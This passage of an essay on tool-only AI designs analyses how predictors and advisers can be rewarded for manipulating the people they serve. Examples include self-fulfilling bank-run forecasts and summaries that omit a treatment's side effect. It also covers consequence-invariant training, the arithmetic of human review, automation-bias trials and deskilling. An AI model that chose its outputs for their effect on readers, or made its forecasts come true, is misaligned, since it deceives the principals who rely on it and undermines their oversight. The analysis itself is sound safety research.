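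*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which experts earn money by improving on earlier forecasts. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, her correction is never tested, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, and her expected score for correcting the solar forecast is 2/9.

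Lenders face this problem too, because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In the lending program described earlier, an applicant with a risk of 0.08 should get a loan, and is worth 20 to the lender on average. But the expected squared error of the prediction for her is about 0.074, compared with 0.020 for an applicant with a risk of 0.02. If the makers keep adjusting the predictor to reduce its average error on approved loans, it may come to assign her a risk of 0.11. The program then refuses her, so the prediction for her no longer counts toward the average.

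Karnofsky saw no reason to expect his tool to trick its user, but these examples show how training could lead it to do so. A predictor that reports whatever leads the principal to the easiest case selects its outputs for their consequences, so it is an agent in the narrow sense, even if its makers asked it only to be accurate.

### What it costs to make honesty pay

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. As Chen and colleagues explain it, an expert has no incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody ever tests. Their remedy is for the principal to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the chance of the action taken. If the principal takes the apparently better action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an honest adviser's expected loss is

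0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2875.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser faces the same expected loss as if the principal could test both actions. Reporting 0.04 for A now raises the expected loss to about 0.60. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to pick.

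The drawback is that the principal must sometimes take an action that looks worse, which here lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.545. She can make the worse action as rare as she likes, but if she takes it once in a thousand times, she has to multiply its score by a thousand, and the adviser's results will depend heavily on luck. Nobody would randomise some decisions this way. A hospital, for example, could hardly give one patient in ten the treatment it believes to be worse in order to give its software an incentive to predict accurately.

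Paying the adviser a share of the result avoids the randomness. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a principal who always follows the recommendation. If success is worth 100 to her and the adviser receives a tenth, the adviser expects 6 from recommending A and 0.50 from recommending B. The principal can also sell the adviser shares in the project at rising prices to learn how promising the adviser thinks it is. An adviser who expects a share to pay 0.60 keeps buying until the price passes 0.60.

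Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about the recommended action's expected value, but not about the spread of possible results or the chance of a particular disaster. Any reward for accuracy on those points would favour actions with predictable results. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to turn out badly. If there are ten possible outcomes, an honest adviser scores ten times as high on a standard accuracy measure for recommending the bad action.

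Shares have a further drawback when the adviser is a capable AI. They align a human consultant with her client by making her want the project to succeed, but tool-only designs are meant to work without such wants. If the principal measures success badly, the adviser is rewarded for doing well on the bad measure. For example, if the principal scored flights by cost alone, the adviser would gain by recommending a cheaper flight that required a night at the airport. Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who did so would profit if it went poorly.

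Competition between advisers is another remedy. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the principal believes the most favourable forecast she receives for each action, and the advisers' scores add up to zero. If one adviser falsely reports 0.04 for A, an honest adviser can report 0.6. The principal then takes A, and the honest adviser can expect to gain about 0.31 at the liar's expense, which is the difference between their expected losses. This works only if the honest adviser knows enough to see that the other is wrong. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further options, including scoring advice against something that happens before the decision.

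In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy specifically for AI, the *counterfactual oracle*. The oracle writes down its forecast, and a random device then hides it from everyone on, say, one occasion in a hundred. The programmers score only the hidden forecasts, by comparing them with what happens. The oracle therefore can't improve its score by influencing the people who read its other forecasts.

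People get no answer on the hidden occasions, which may be a minor drawback. A bigger drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The route planner's first forecast, 26 minutes, was of this kind. It would have been correct if nobody had read it, but it was 14 minutes too low once a thousand drivers had followed it. A counterfactual oracle is therefore more useful for predicting things its readers have little influence over, such as next week's weather. To compare A with B, the programmers would also need the principal to try both actions on hidden occasions.

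### Consequence invariance, step by step

These remedies still reward advisers for how things turn out, but arrange the rewards so that lying doesn't pay. LawZero wants to leave such rewards out of the predictor's training altogether. Bengio and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure:

1. The designers fix a set of past records before training starts. They train the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from those records and a broad set of starting assumptions. Nothing that an answer later causes can change this target.
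2. They exclude any signal that rewards, penalises or ranks a predictor according to what its answers lead to, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. They also can't choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release.
3. They distinguish the predictor's estimate from the number that the scaffold publishes. Publishing is an action, and the predictor has to learn to answer questions about its effects, as it would for any other action. No training signal flows back from those effects.
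4. If people later record what happened after a forecast, they may add this to the data for a new training run as an ordinary observation, but they don't use it to adjust the current predictor.

Training may therefore penalise a predictor for being wrong about what a forecast would cause, but not for causing it.

In the example with actions A and B, this removes the reward for lying. Suppose the records contain a thousand past attempts at each action, with 600 successes for A and 50 for B. A predictor that reports 0.04 for A raises its average loss on A's records from 0.24 to about 0.55 and gains nothing, because the records stay the same whatever the principal does next. The predictor still needs records of both actions. If people had hardly ever tried A, it would have no incentive to misreport A's chance of success but could still be badly wrong.

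Many current chatbots would fail the second step because their makers often train them on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that this explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the raters. A company that adopted LawZero's rule would also have to stop choosing new versions of its predictor based on how customers fared with earlier ones.

Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. If the past gives no reason to distinguish two possible futures and their labels are swapped everywhere, consequence-invariant training must treat the relabelled predictor just as it treated the original. Training that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of the two futures would fail this requirement, because after the swap it would reward the opposite behaviour.

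They illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast of an upward step affects how likely that step is. A predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number to +5, by pushing it up when it is below +5 and down when it is above. A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. But it could still steer the number back to zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry also doesn't apply to events that the past already determines.

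Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have the symmetry, but not every predictor that appears along the way, since an untrained predictor will almost certainly lack it. They concede that this property is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour. Exactly how the symmetry relates to the plainer rule in the second step is also a question for future work.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

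A predictor trained in this way still can't give the newspaper a single probability of a bank run, because the probability depends on what the newspaper prints. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the predictor what the probability would be if it answered q, and repeat the question for different values of q. The scaffold can then look for a value of q for which the predictor's estimate is also q.

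Bengio and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem. Perhaps no newspaper has ever announced a 90% chance of a run on a healthy bank, so the records may not show how depositors would react. The researchers suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. But a predictor trained on these simple cases may still misjudge how frightened depositors would behave.

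Correct answers to every question still leave the newspaper with three accurate forecasts to choose from (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), and LawZero's two papers suggest different ways to choose. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested that one could choose without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits least about the future, which is 0.6 because it is closest to an even chance. In July, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the scaffold choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, which may include preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, here 0.1.

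Under the March suggestion, the newspaper would announce a 60% chance of a run and so make that the actual chance, even though announcing 10% would have been just as truthful. The July rule is clearly better for the depositors. Accuracy alone wouldn't have led to the July rule, since forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

But under the July rule, the newspaper's software is choosing the bank's future, although people asked it only for a forecast. This doesn't take a sophisticated agent, since a line of code that sorts three numbers by predicted harm is enough. The values in that code come from the people who wrote the criterion, as they did in the lending rule. This supports the dependence form of the delegation objection, because an honest forecast from a system with no goals partly decides what happens. It also counts against C2, at least for this decision.

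Other cases are harder because people disagree about which outcome is worse. If two forecasts of house prices would each come true once published, sellers will prefer the higher one and first-time buyers the lower. When no forecast would come true once published, as with the two roads, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the one that has the smallest error. For the commuters, this is the forecast of 30 minutes, which is still wrong by ten minutes.

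### Does a disinterested predictor predict worse?

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own influence, but that if it takes that influence into account, it may have an incentive to change the world so that its forecasts come true.

The route planner's 14-minute error shows that the first risk is real. It affects counterfactual oracles more than LawZero's predictor, which is supposed to model the effects of publishing a forecast. LawZero's predictor gives up the extra accuracy that a forecaster can gain by steering events, which can be considerable. Honestly forecasting a 10% chance of a bank run has an expected loss of 0.09. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 0.946 and the expected loss is 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. Training a forecaster purely on its score after publication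 would therefore reward it for starting the panic.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest unless it is completely certain of some outcome. A small lie reduces accuracy very little but can make the event more predictable. If the newspaper prints 0.08 instead of 0.10, the actual probability falls to about 0.093. The mismatch adds less than 0.0002 to the expected loss, while the lower uncertainty reduces it by almost 0.006. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

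Self-consistency doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the bank example, 0.6 is self-consistent, but its expected loss of 0.24 is the highest of the three fixed points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where repeatedly retraining a model on data it has influenced leads to a stable result with the highest possible loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events and still match the outcomes so closely that no efficient test can tell the difference, but asks whether such predictors are valuable.

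The critics are right that a disinterested predictor will sometimes score worse. But when the better score would come from making a bank run nearly certain, depositors are better off with the lower score. The criticism is more serious if the predictor is bad at the hypothetical questions, because it would then make avoidable errors about its own influence that benefit nobody.

### The cheapest cure

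A system that writes a paragraph of advice can influence its readers in far more ways than the newspaper, which could do so only through a single number. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gives the example of asking a program for the cheapest cure for a disease, where much can depend on how the program chooses among explanations.

Suppose treatment X costs 200 per patient and causes a serious side effect in one patient in fifty, while treatment Y costs 260 and is harmless. Doctors who read a full summary of both prescribe Y. Doctors who read a summary that omits the side effect prescribe X, even though every sentence in that summary may be true. If a program searches over treatments and then describes what it found, the search doesn't reward leaving anything out. But if it searches over texts and scores each by the predicted cost per cure after doctors have read it, the summary without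 the side effect scores better, because it brings the cost down from 260 to 200.

In the second program, the action is displaying text, and the reader's reaction is a step in the plan. A person still reads the result before anything happens, as Karnofsky wanted, but the program has chosen that result for what the person will do after reading it. This doesn't require any hostility toward doctors or desire for power, and the program's makers could have written it by accident, by applying the cost formula to the output instead of the treatment.

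Consequence invariance alone doesn't prevent this, because it governs how LawZero trains the predictor, not how a scaffold selects wording. In LawZero's design, a separate generator writes the explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues say it doesn't matter if some of these are misleading or self-serving, as long as the neutral predictor evaluates them. This evaluation should catch a false claim about treatment X, but it may miss an omission if the predictor only checks whether each sentence is true.

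The scaffold could give the predictor a better query about what a doctor would believe about side effects after reading the summary. It could then compare that belief with the predictor's own estimate of the side effects and reject summaries where the two differ widely. This also selects words for their effect on the reader, but the effect is an accurate belief, and people can inspect the rule that defines it. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs to check, because a summary that is accurate about side effects could mislead doctors about how long the treatment takes to work.

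## What human approval adds when the system knows more

A doctor who reads an honest and complete summary of two treatments still has to decide whether to believe it. If the system that wrote it knows far more about the treatments than she does, her approval may add very little. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that anyone who decides to build a planning oracle should understand, in technical terms, what people gain by routing its plans through a human. That gain depends largely on whether the human can tell a good plan from a bad one.

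### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Yudkowsky gave two examples of advice that people would have to take on faith. In the first, Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, recommends a pawn move and predicts that you will lose the game without it. The explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, ending in positions that the program has rated by formula. In the second, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and nobody can verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but a scientist who relies on one is trusting a second machine. She could also make the protein and test it, which takes much longer than reading an explanation but doesn't require understanding the oracle's reasoning.

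Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. Computer scientists took about thirty years to write a program that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, yet anyone can check one of its solutions by turning the cube. Checking that no shorter solution exists is far harder. A passenger can confirm in a few seconds that a flight costs 240 and lands at six, but she can't confirm that she has a 70% chance of making her connection. A manager in a supply negotiation can see at once whether an offer exceeds her price limit, though she may not know until the autumn whether it was wise to concede on price in March.

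In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky proposed letting the user question the plan. A fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, would print the plan and answer questions about it, such as how the plan would affect some particular thing. This helps with any side effect the user thinks to ask about. But the answers come from the same model of the world that produced the plan, so if the model is wrong about a side effect, the answer will be wrong too. Yudkowsky replied that in the theoretical design they were discussing, nobody would even know what the program's internal models referred to.

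### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where managers approve proposals from people who know more than they do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

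Whoever has the information about the options has real authority over the decision. A superior who knows the options chooses for herself, but one who knows little about them does best to accept her subordinate's proposal, provided their aims are not too far apart, because she might pick something worse.

In a simplified version of their model, the best project is worth B to the superior. She finds out which one it is with probability q. If she doesn't, her adviser has a recommendation with probability s, and following it brings her an average share c of B. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is

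qB + (1 − q) × s × c × B,

so each extra percentage point of q is worth 1% of (1 − sc)B.

If B is 1,000, an extra percentage point is worth 2.80 with a fairly good adviser (s = 0.90, c = 0.80) and about 0.60 with an excellent one (s = 0.99, c = 0.95). A sensible superior will therefore put less effort into checking as her adviser improves. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before "mindlessly" carrying them out. The model suggests that checking less can be quite reasonable, although it also makes a person less likely to notice if the adviser gets worse.

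Someone who nearly always follows an AI adviser keeps the formal authority to decide but gives up most of the real authority, as the banks that relied on SCHUFA's scores did. The dependence form of the delegation objection is largely right about such cases. But formal authority is useful even when nobody exercises it, because the holder can overrule the adviser as soon as she learns of a reason to. For example, a bank that discovers a fault in a credit score can stop using the score the same day.

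Two of Aghion and Tirole's conclusions change if the adviser has no goals. In their model, a subordinate whose aims differ a lot from his superior's may withhold information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. A tool without goals has no such reason. They also find that a superior may gain by giving up formal authority, since a subordinate who can't be overruled will work harder to find good projects. Software doesn't require this incentive, so people have less reason to give up the right to overrule it.

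Aghion and Tirole distinguish *hard* information, which the recipient can verify instantly and without effort, from *soft* information, which the recipient can't verify and can only treat as a suggestion. The solution to the Rubik's Cube is hard information, and the claim about the protein is soft. Aghion and Tirole also observe that a superior who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each and ends up endorsing many poor projects.

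It also matters when the person gets involved. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before it was submitted. Benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, gives the example of public consultations, where thousands of people may write in about a proposed law. Civil servants used to read the replies and sort them by theme, and some departments want AI to do this. Deciding which themes are important is partly a value judgement, and it affects which policies look reasonable. An official who then chooses freely among these policies has real authority over the last step, but the software has already influenced her options.

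### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gives wrong advice with probability e. A reviewer catches a share d of the errors but also wrongly overrides a share f of the good advice. The probability of a wrong decision after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Let the reviewer catch half of the errors and override 5% of the good advice. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the result is

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14,

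so review removes nearly a third of the mistakes. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer produces

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059,

almost three times as many mistakes as the system would make alone. She is as careful as before, but there are now very few errors to catch and a great deal of good advice to spoil.

Review reduces mistakes when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good advice she overrides. For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and overrides 5% of the good advice, the break-even error rate is one in eleven, or about 9%. If the system errs 2% of the time, she reduces mistakes only if she overrides good advice less than about 1% of the time while still catching half of the errors.

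The formula holds only if overriding bad advice always leads to the right decision. That is true for a loan, where the only alternative to a wrong approval is a refusal. It is less likely for a cancelled flight with twenty possible replacements. If a third of the reviewer's corrections are wrong, review cuts the error rate from 0.20 to only about 0.17.

The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. For a company whose software approves payments, paying a fraudster might cost 20 times as much as wrongly holding up an honest invoice. If 2% of payments would go to fraudsters without review, the expected cost per payment is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, measured in units of the cost of one wrongly held invoice. If review cuts that to 1% but wrongly holds up honest invoices in 4.9% of cases, the expected cost is 0.01 × 20 + 0.049, or about 0.25. The company should keep the reviewer even though she makes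 more mistakes than she prevents, because hers cost much less. This is often the best argument for requiring human approval of drastic actions, where a wrongful refusal only causes a delay.

Finally, d and f may change as the system improves. A reviewer who has seen no errors for a month may look less closely, which lowers d. She may also override the system less often, which lowers f. We can find out which effect is larger only by observing reviewers.

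#### Reviewing only some cases

The same reviewer can help an accurate system if she sees only the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the system makes 20 errors in a thousand decisions and flags for her the 50 decisions it rates most likely to be wrong. If 15 of the errors are among those 50, she corrects 7.5 on average and turns 1.75 correct decisions into errors. That leaves about 14 errors, compared with 20 without her and 59 if she had reviewed everything. If only 5 of the errors are among the 50, she corrects 2.5 and introduces 2.25, so the total stays at almost 20.

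Selective review therefore depends on estimating how likely each forecast is to be wrong. A well-calibrated predictor can provide that estimate, and the scaffold can send every forecast in an uncertain range to a person. But the reviewer will never see the forecasts that are confidently wrong, because they fall outside that range.

### What happens when people use AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance as a multiple of the typical spread of results. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

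The result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the combined systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to approving a tool's advice.

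One of the studies in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The formula for review supports this. To reach 90%, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people judging hotel reviews must have rejected at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors.

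The averages hide large differences between experiments, most of which took place in laboratories and predate current models. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, where cooperation may be most useful. In tasks that involved creating something, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, which weakens the hope that better explanations will solve Yudkowsky's problem.

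#### Physicians with chatbots

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration.

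The physicians could use the model as they liked, so some may have rejected correct answers and others may never have asked the right question. The trial can't separate these explanations. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised trial found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 for patient-care tasks, and other work suggests larger benefits when physicians are trained or when the AI is part of a collaborative procedure.

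Even trained physicians can be misled by bad advice, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians were free to ignore the AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other could consult suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the suggestions, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower.

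This shows that errors get past trained reviewers, but not whether the physicians would have been better off without the system. That also depends on how often a real system makes such errors and how much its good advice helps.

#### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An experiment with mammograms comes closer to measuring d and f. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

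| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives d, the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists replaced with the correct rating. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives f, which is between about 18% and 20%. The system got 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, an error rate of 30%. Review by the very experienced radiologists would reduce this to about 29%, while review by the inexperienced ones would raise it to about 38%.

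If the system erred in 5% of cases, the same figures imply that the very experienced radiologists would err in nearly 20%. That estimate is probably too high, because radiologists who had used such a reliable system for years would presumably override it less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice, since the suggestions were simulated.

Human approval seems to be a weaker safeguard when the system's output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

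#### Warnings about particular cases

A newer trial tested something close to selective review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

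This is encouraging because it suggests that reviewers do better when told where to look. But the physicians received both kinds of information at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much the traffic light contributed. Also, half of the recommendations were wrong, which made warnings unusually useful. In a clinic where one recommendation in fifty is wrong, most red lights might be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

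Another approach is to deliberately slow people down so that they think harder about an output. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) reports that oversight often becomes procedural, and describes methods of this kind, called "cognitive forcing functions". They may work in one setting and fail in another. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that nobody has yet established a general approach that reliably makes AI-assisted decisions more accurate.

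#### Evidence that people don't simply follow

AI assistance does not always make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items outside medicine from a low-confidence group, where human judgement is most needed. The model was right on 46 of them, and one form of assistance raised people's accuracy on those by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 items the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

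It seems too harsh to call this difference a sign of overreliance, as the paper does. People who followed the model blindly would have done worse on the 76 items where it was wrong. These people apparently did no worse on those items, and they did better on the ones where the model was right. Averaged over all 122 items, the two figures give a gain of about 10 points.

A trial with real patients also found little sign of blind copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared consultations with and without PreA, a chatbot that patients use before seeing a specialist. A classifier identified which patients had used PreA from the physicians' notes little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

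The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt what the PreA chatbot wrote. This is good evidence that PreA didn't change their decisions much. But if PreA usually suggested what a physician would have done anyway, the notes would be the same whether physicians followed it or ignored it. Researchers would need wrong suggestions to test whether physicians catch them, and they can't ethically plant those in the care of real patients.

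### Losing the skill to review

A person who rarely makes a decision unaided may get worse at it, and will then also be worse at catching the system's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight adenomas. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

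After AI was introduced, the doctors still did some examinations without it, and Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

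This is a large drop in a short time, and loss of skill may not be the whole explanation. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation, and may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill, so the direct evidence comes from 19 doctors.

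The AI may still help patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether some of this gap arose because doctors accustomed to AI had become worse without it, which would make the AI look better than it is. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before. In a trial at her own institution, AI made no significant difference.

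In a position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends regular "AI-off" practice so that doctors keep the ability to judge for themselves. It also warns of "never-skilling", where doctors who train with AI never acquire that ability. If AI improves care, practising without it on real patients means giving some of them worse care, so old or simulated cases would be preferable. Hospitals would then have to pay doctors for time spent not treating patients.

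### Advanced chess

In advanced chess, human players may consult programs during the game. According to Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters let the program do most of the playing, but still won games by choosing well among the moves it suggested.

By around 2007, programs had become so strong that human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In the terms used above, the program's error rate had fallen below the break-even point for review, and misclicks had become part of f. People now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings.

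Chess may be a poor guide to decisions in which people's wishes matter. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a player knows nothing about the goal that the program lacks. A passenger who wants to get to Lisbon knows whether she would rather arrive tonight or sleep in her own bed, and a program that forecasts delays much better than she does may still get her preference wrong. When she rejects its choice for that reason, she is the better judge of what matters, just as the people classifying birds were better than the AI at the part that mattered.

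### What people can do besides approving each decision

Opening preparation suggests that people who can't improve individual decisions can still contribute before the system starts. A lender who sets the gain and loss figures in a lending rule, or a manager who sets a price ceiling for a negotiator, needs to know what she wants and how much she is prepared to lose, but she doesn't need to know more than the system about any particular applicant or offer. A ceiling also applies to every decision, including those she would have approved without reading.

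People can also review a decision after it has been carried out. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which a subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. If the passenger's program books a flight immediately and she can cancel it within an hour for a fee of 30, she will cancel only when another option is worth over 30 more to her, so small disagreements stand. This works for bookings, but a surgeon can't reverse the removal of an organ, and a lender may be unable to recover money it has already paid out.

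Audits are useful for decisions that are too expensive to check one by one. Gwern mentions Nick Bostrom's point that people can verify a random sample of an oracle's answers even if they can't verify all of them. Suppose a company makes 10,000 automated decisions a month, and experts carefully recheck 200 of them. They should find about 4 errors if the true error rate is 2%, and about 16 if it has risen to 8%. If the company investigates whenever they find 9 or more, it will raise a false alarm about one month in fifty when the rate is 2%, and will miss a rate of 8% about as rarely.

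A small audit would have exposed the problem with Michigan's MiDAS. Since 85% of the fraud findings it made alone were wrong, officials who properly rechecked 20 of them would have expected to find 17 mistakes. But a sample is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, auditors who check 200 of them have a 2% chance of drawing it. They also can't check a decision whose result nobody learns, such as the refusal of a loan.

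People can also help with exceptions, especially when they have information the system never received. A passenger may have broken her leg since she last updated her calendar, and an assessor who visits an elderly person at home may notice things the form doesn't ask about. Such a reviewer can catch errors that even a more capable system would make. The assessors who used Australia's aged-care tool met the applicants but could not override its result, so they could not correct it when they noticed something it had missed.

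All of these powers depend on the system not interfering with them, and a tool without goals has no reason to interfere, even if people follow its advice every day. People do often lose real authority over single decisions, as the dependence form claims, but keeping the system a tool may still protect them.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Benjosaur observes that requiring a human to make the decision is more demanding than requiring a human to be accountable for it, since an official could offer to take the blame for decisions she doesn't make. Her offer wouldn't improve any single decision, but people harmed by one would have somebody to complain to, and she would have a reason to pay for audits. But it is unfair to blame a clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day and has no way to check them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after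 the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The people who chose the system, set its limits and decided how many cases the clerk would review had more control over the outcome than the clerk did.

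## Why advice gives way to delegation, and whether that defeats tool-only designs

The clerk who approves 400 software recommendations a day costs her employer money and slows down its work. If a rival company lets its software act without a clerk, her employer may have to do the same or lose customers. The capability form of the delegation objection succeeds against tool-only designs only if this competitive pressure is so strong that nobody can forgo delegation for long.

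In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents get more done than tool AIs because they don't need people to carry out their decisions. He also thinks agents become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from.

### The slowest step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, and engineers make everything else k times faster, the whole process becomes

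1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

times faster. With h = 0.5, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and no value of k can make it more than twice as fast. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. However good the program becomes, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while a rival without an overseer has no such limit.

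The reviewer's share of the cost also grows as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If the computation for one decision and the reviewer's time each cost $1 today, a fourfold yearly fall would bring the computation down to about 1.6 cents in three years, while the reviewer would still cost $1. Removing her would halve the total cost today, but in three years it would cut the cost by a factor of 65, even if she were still as good at her job.

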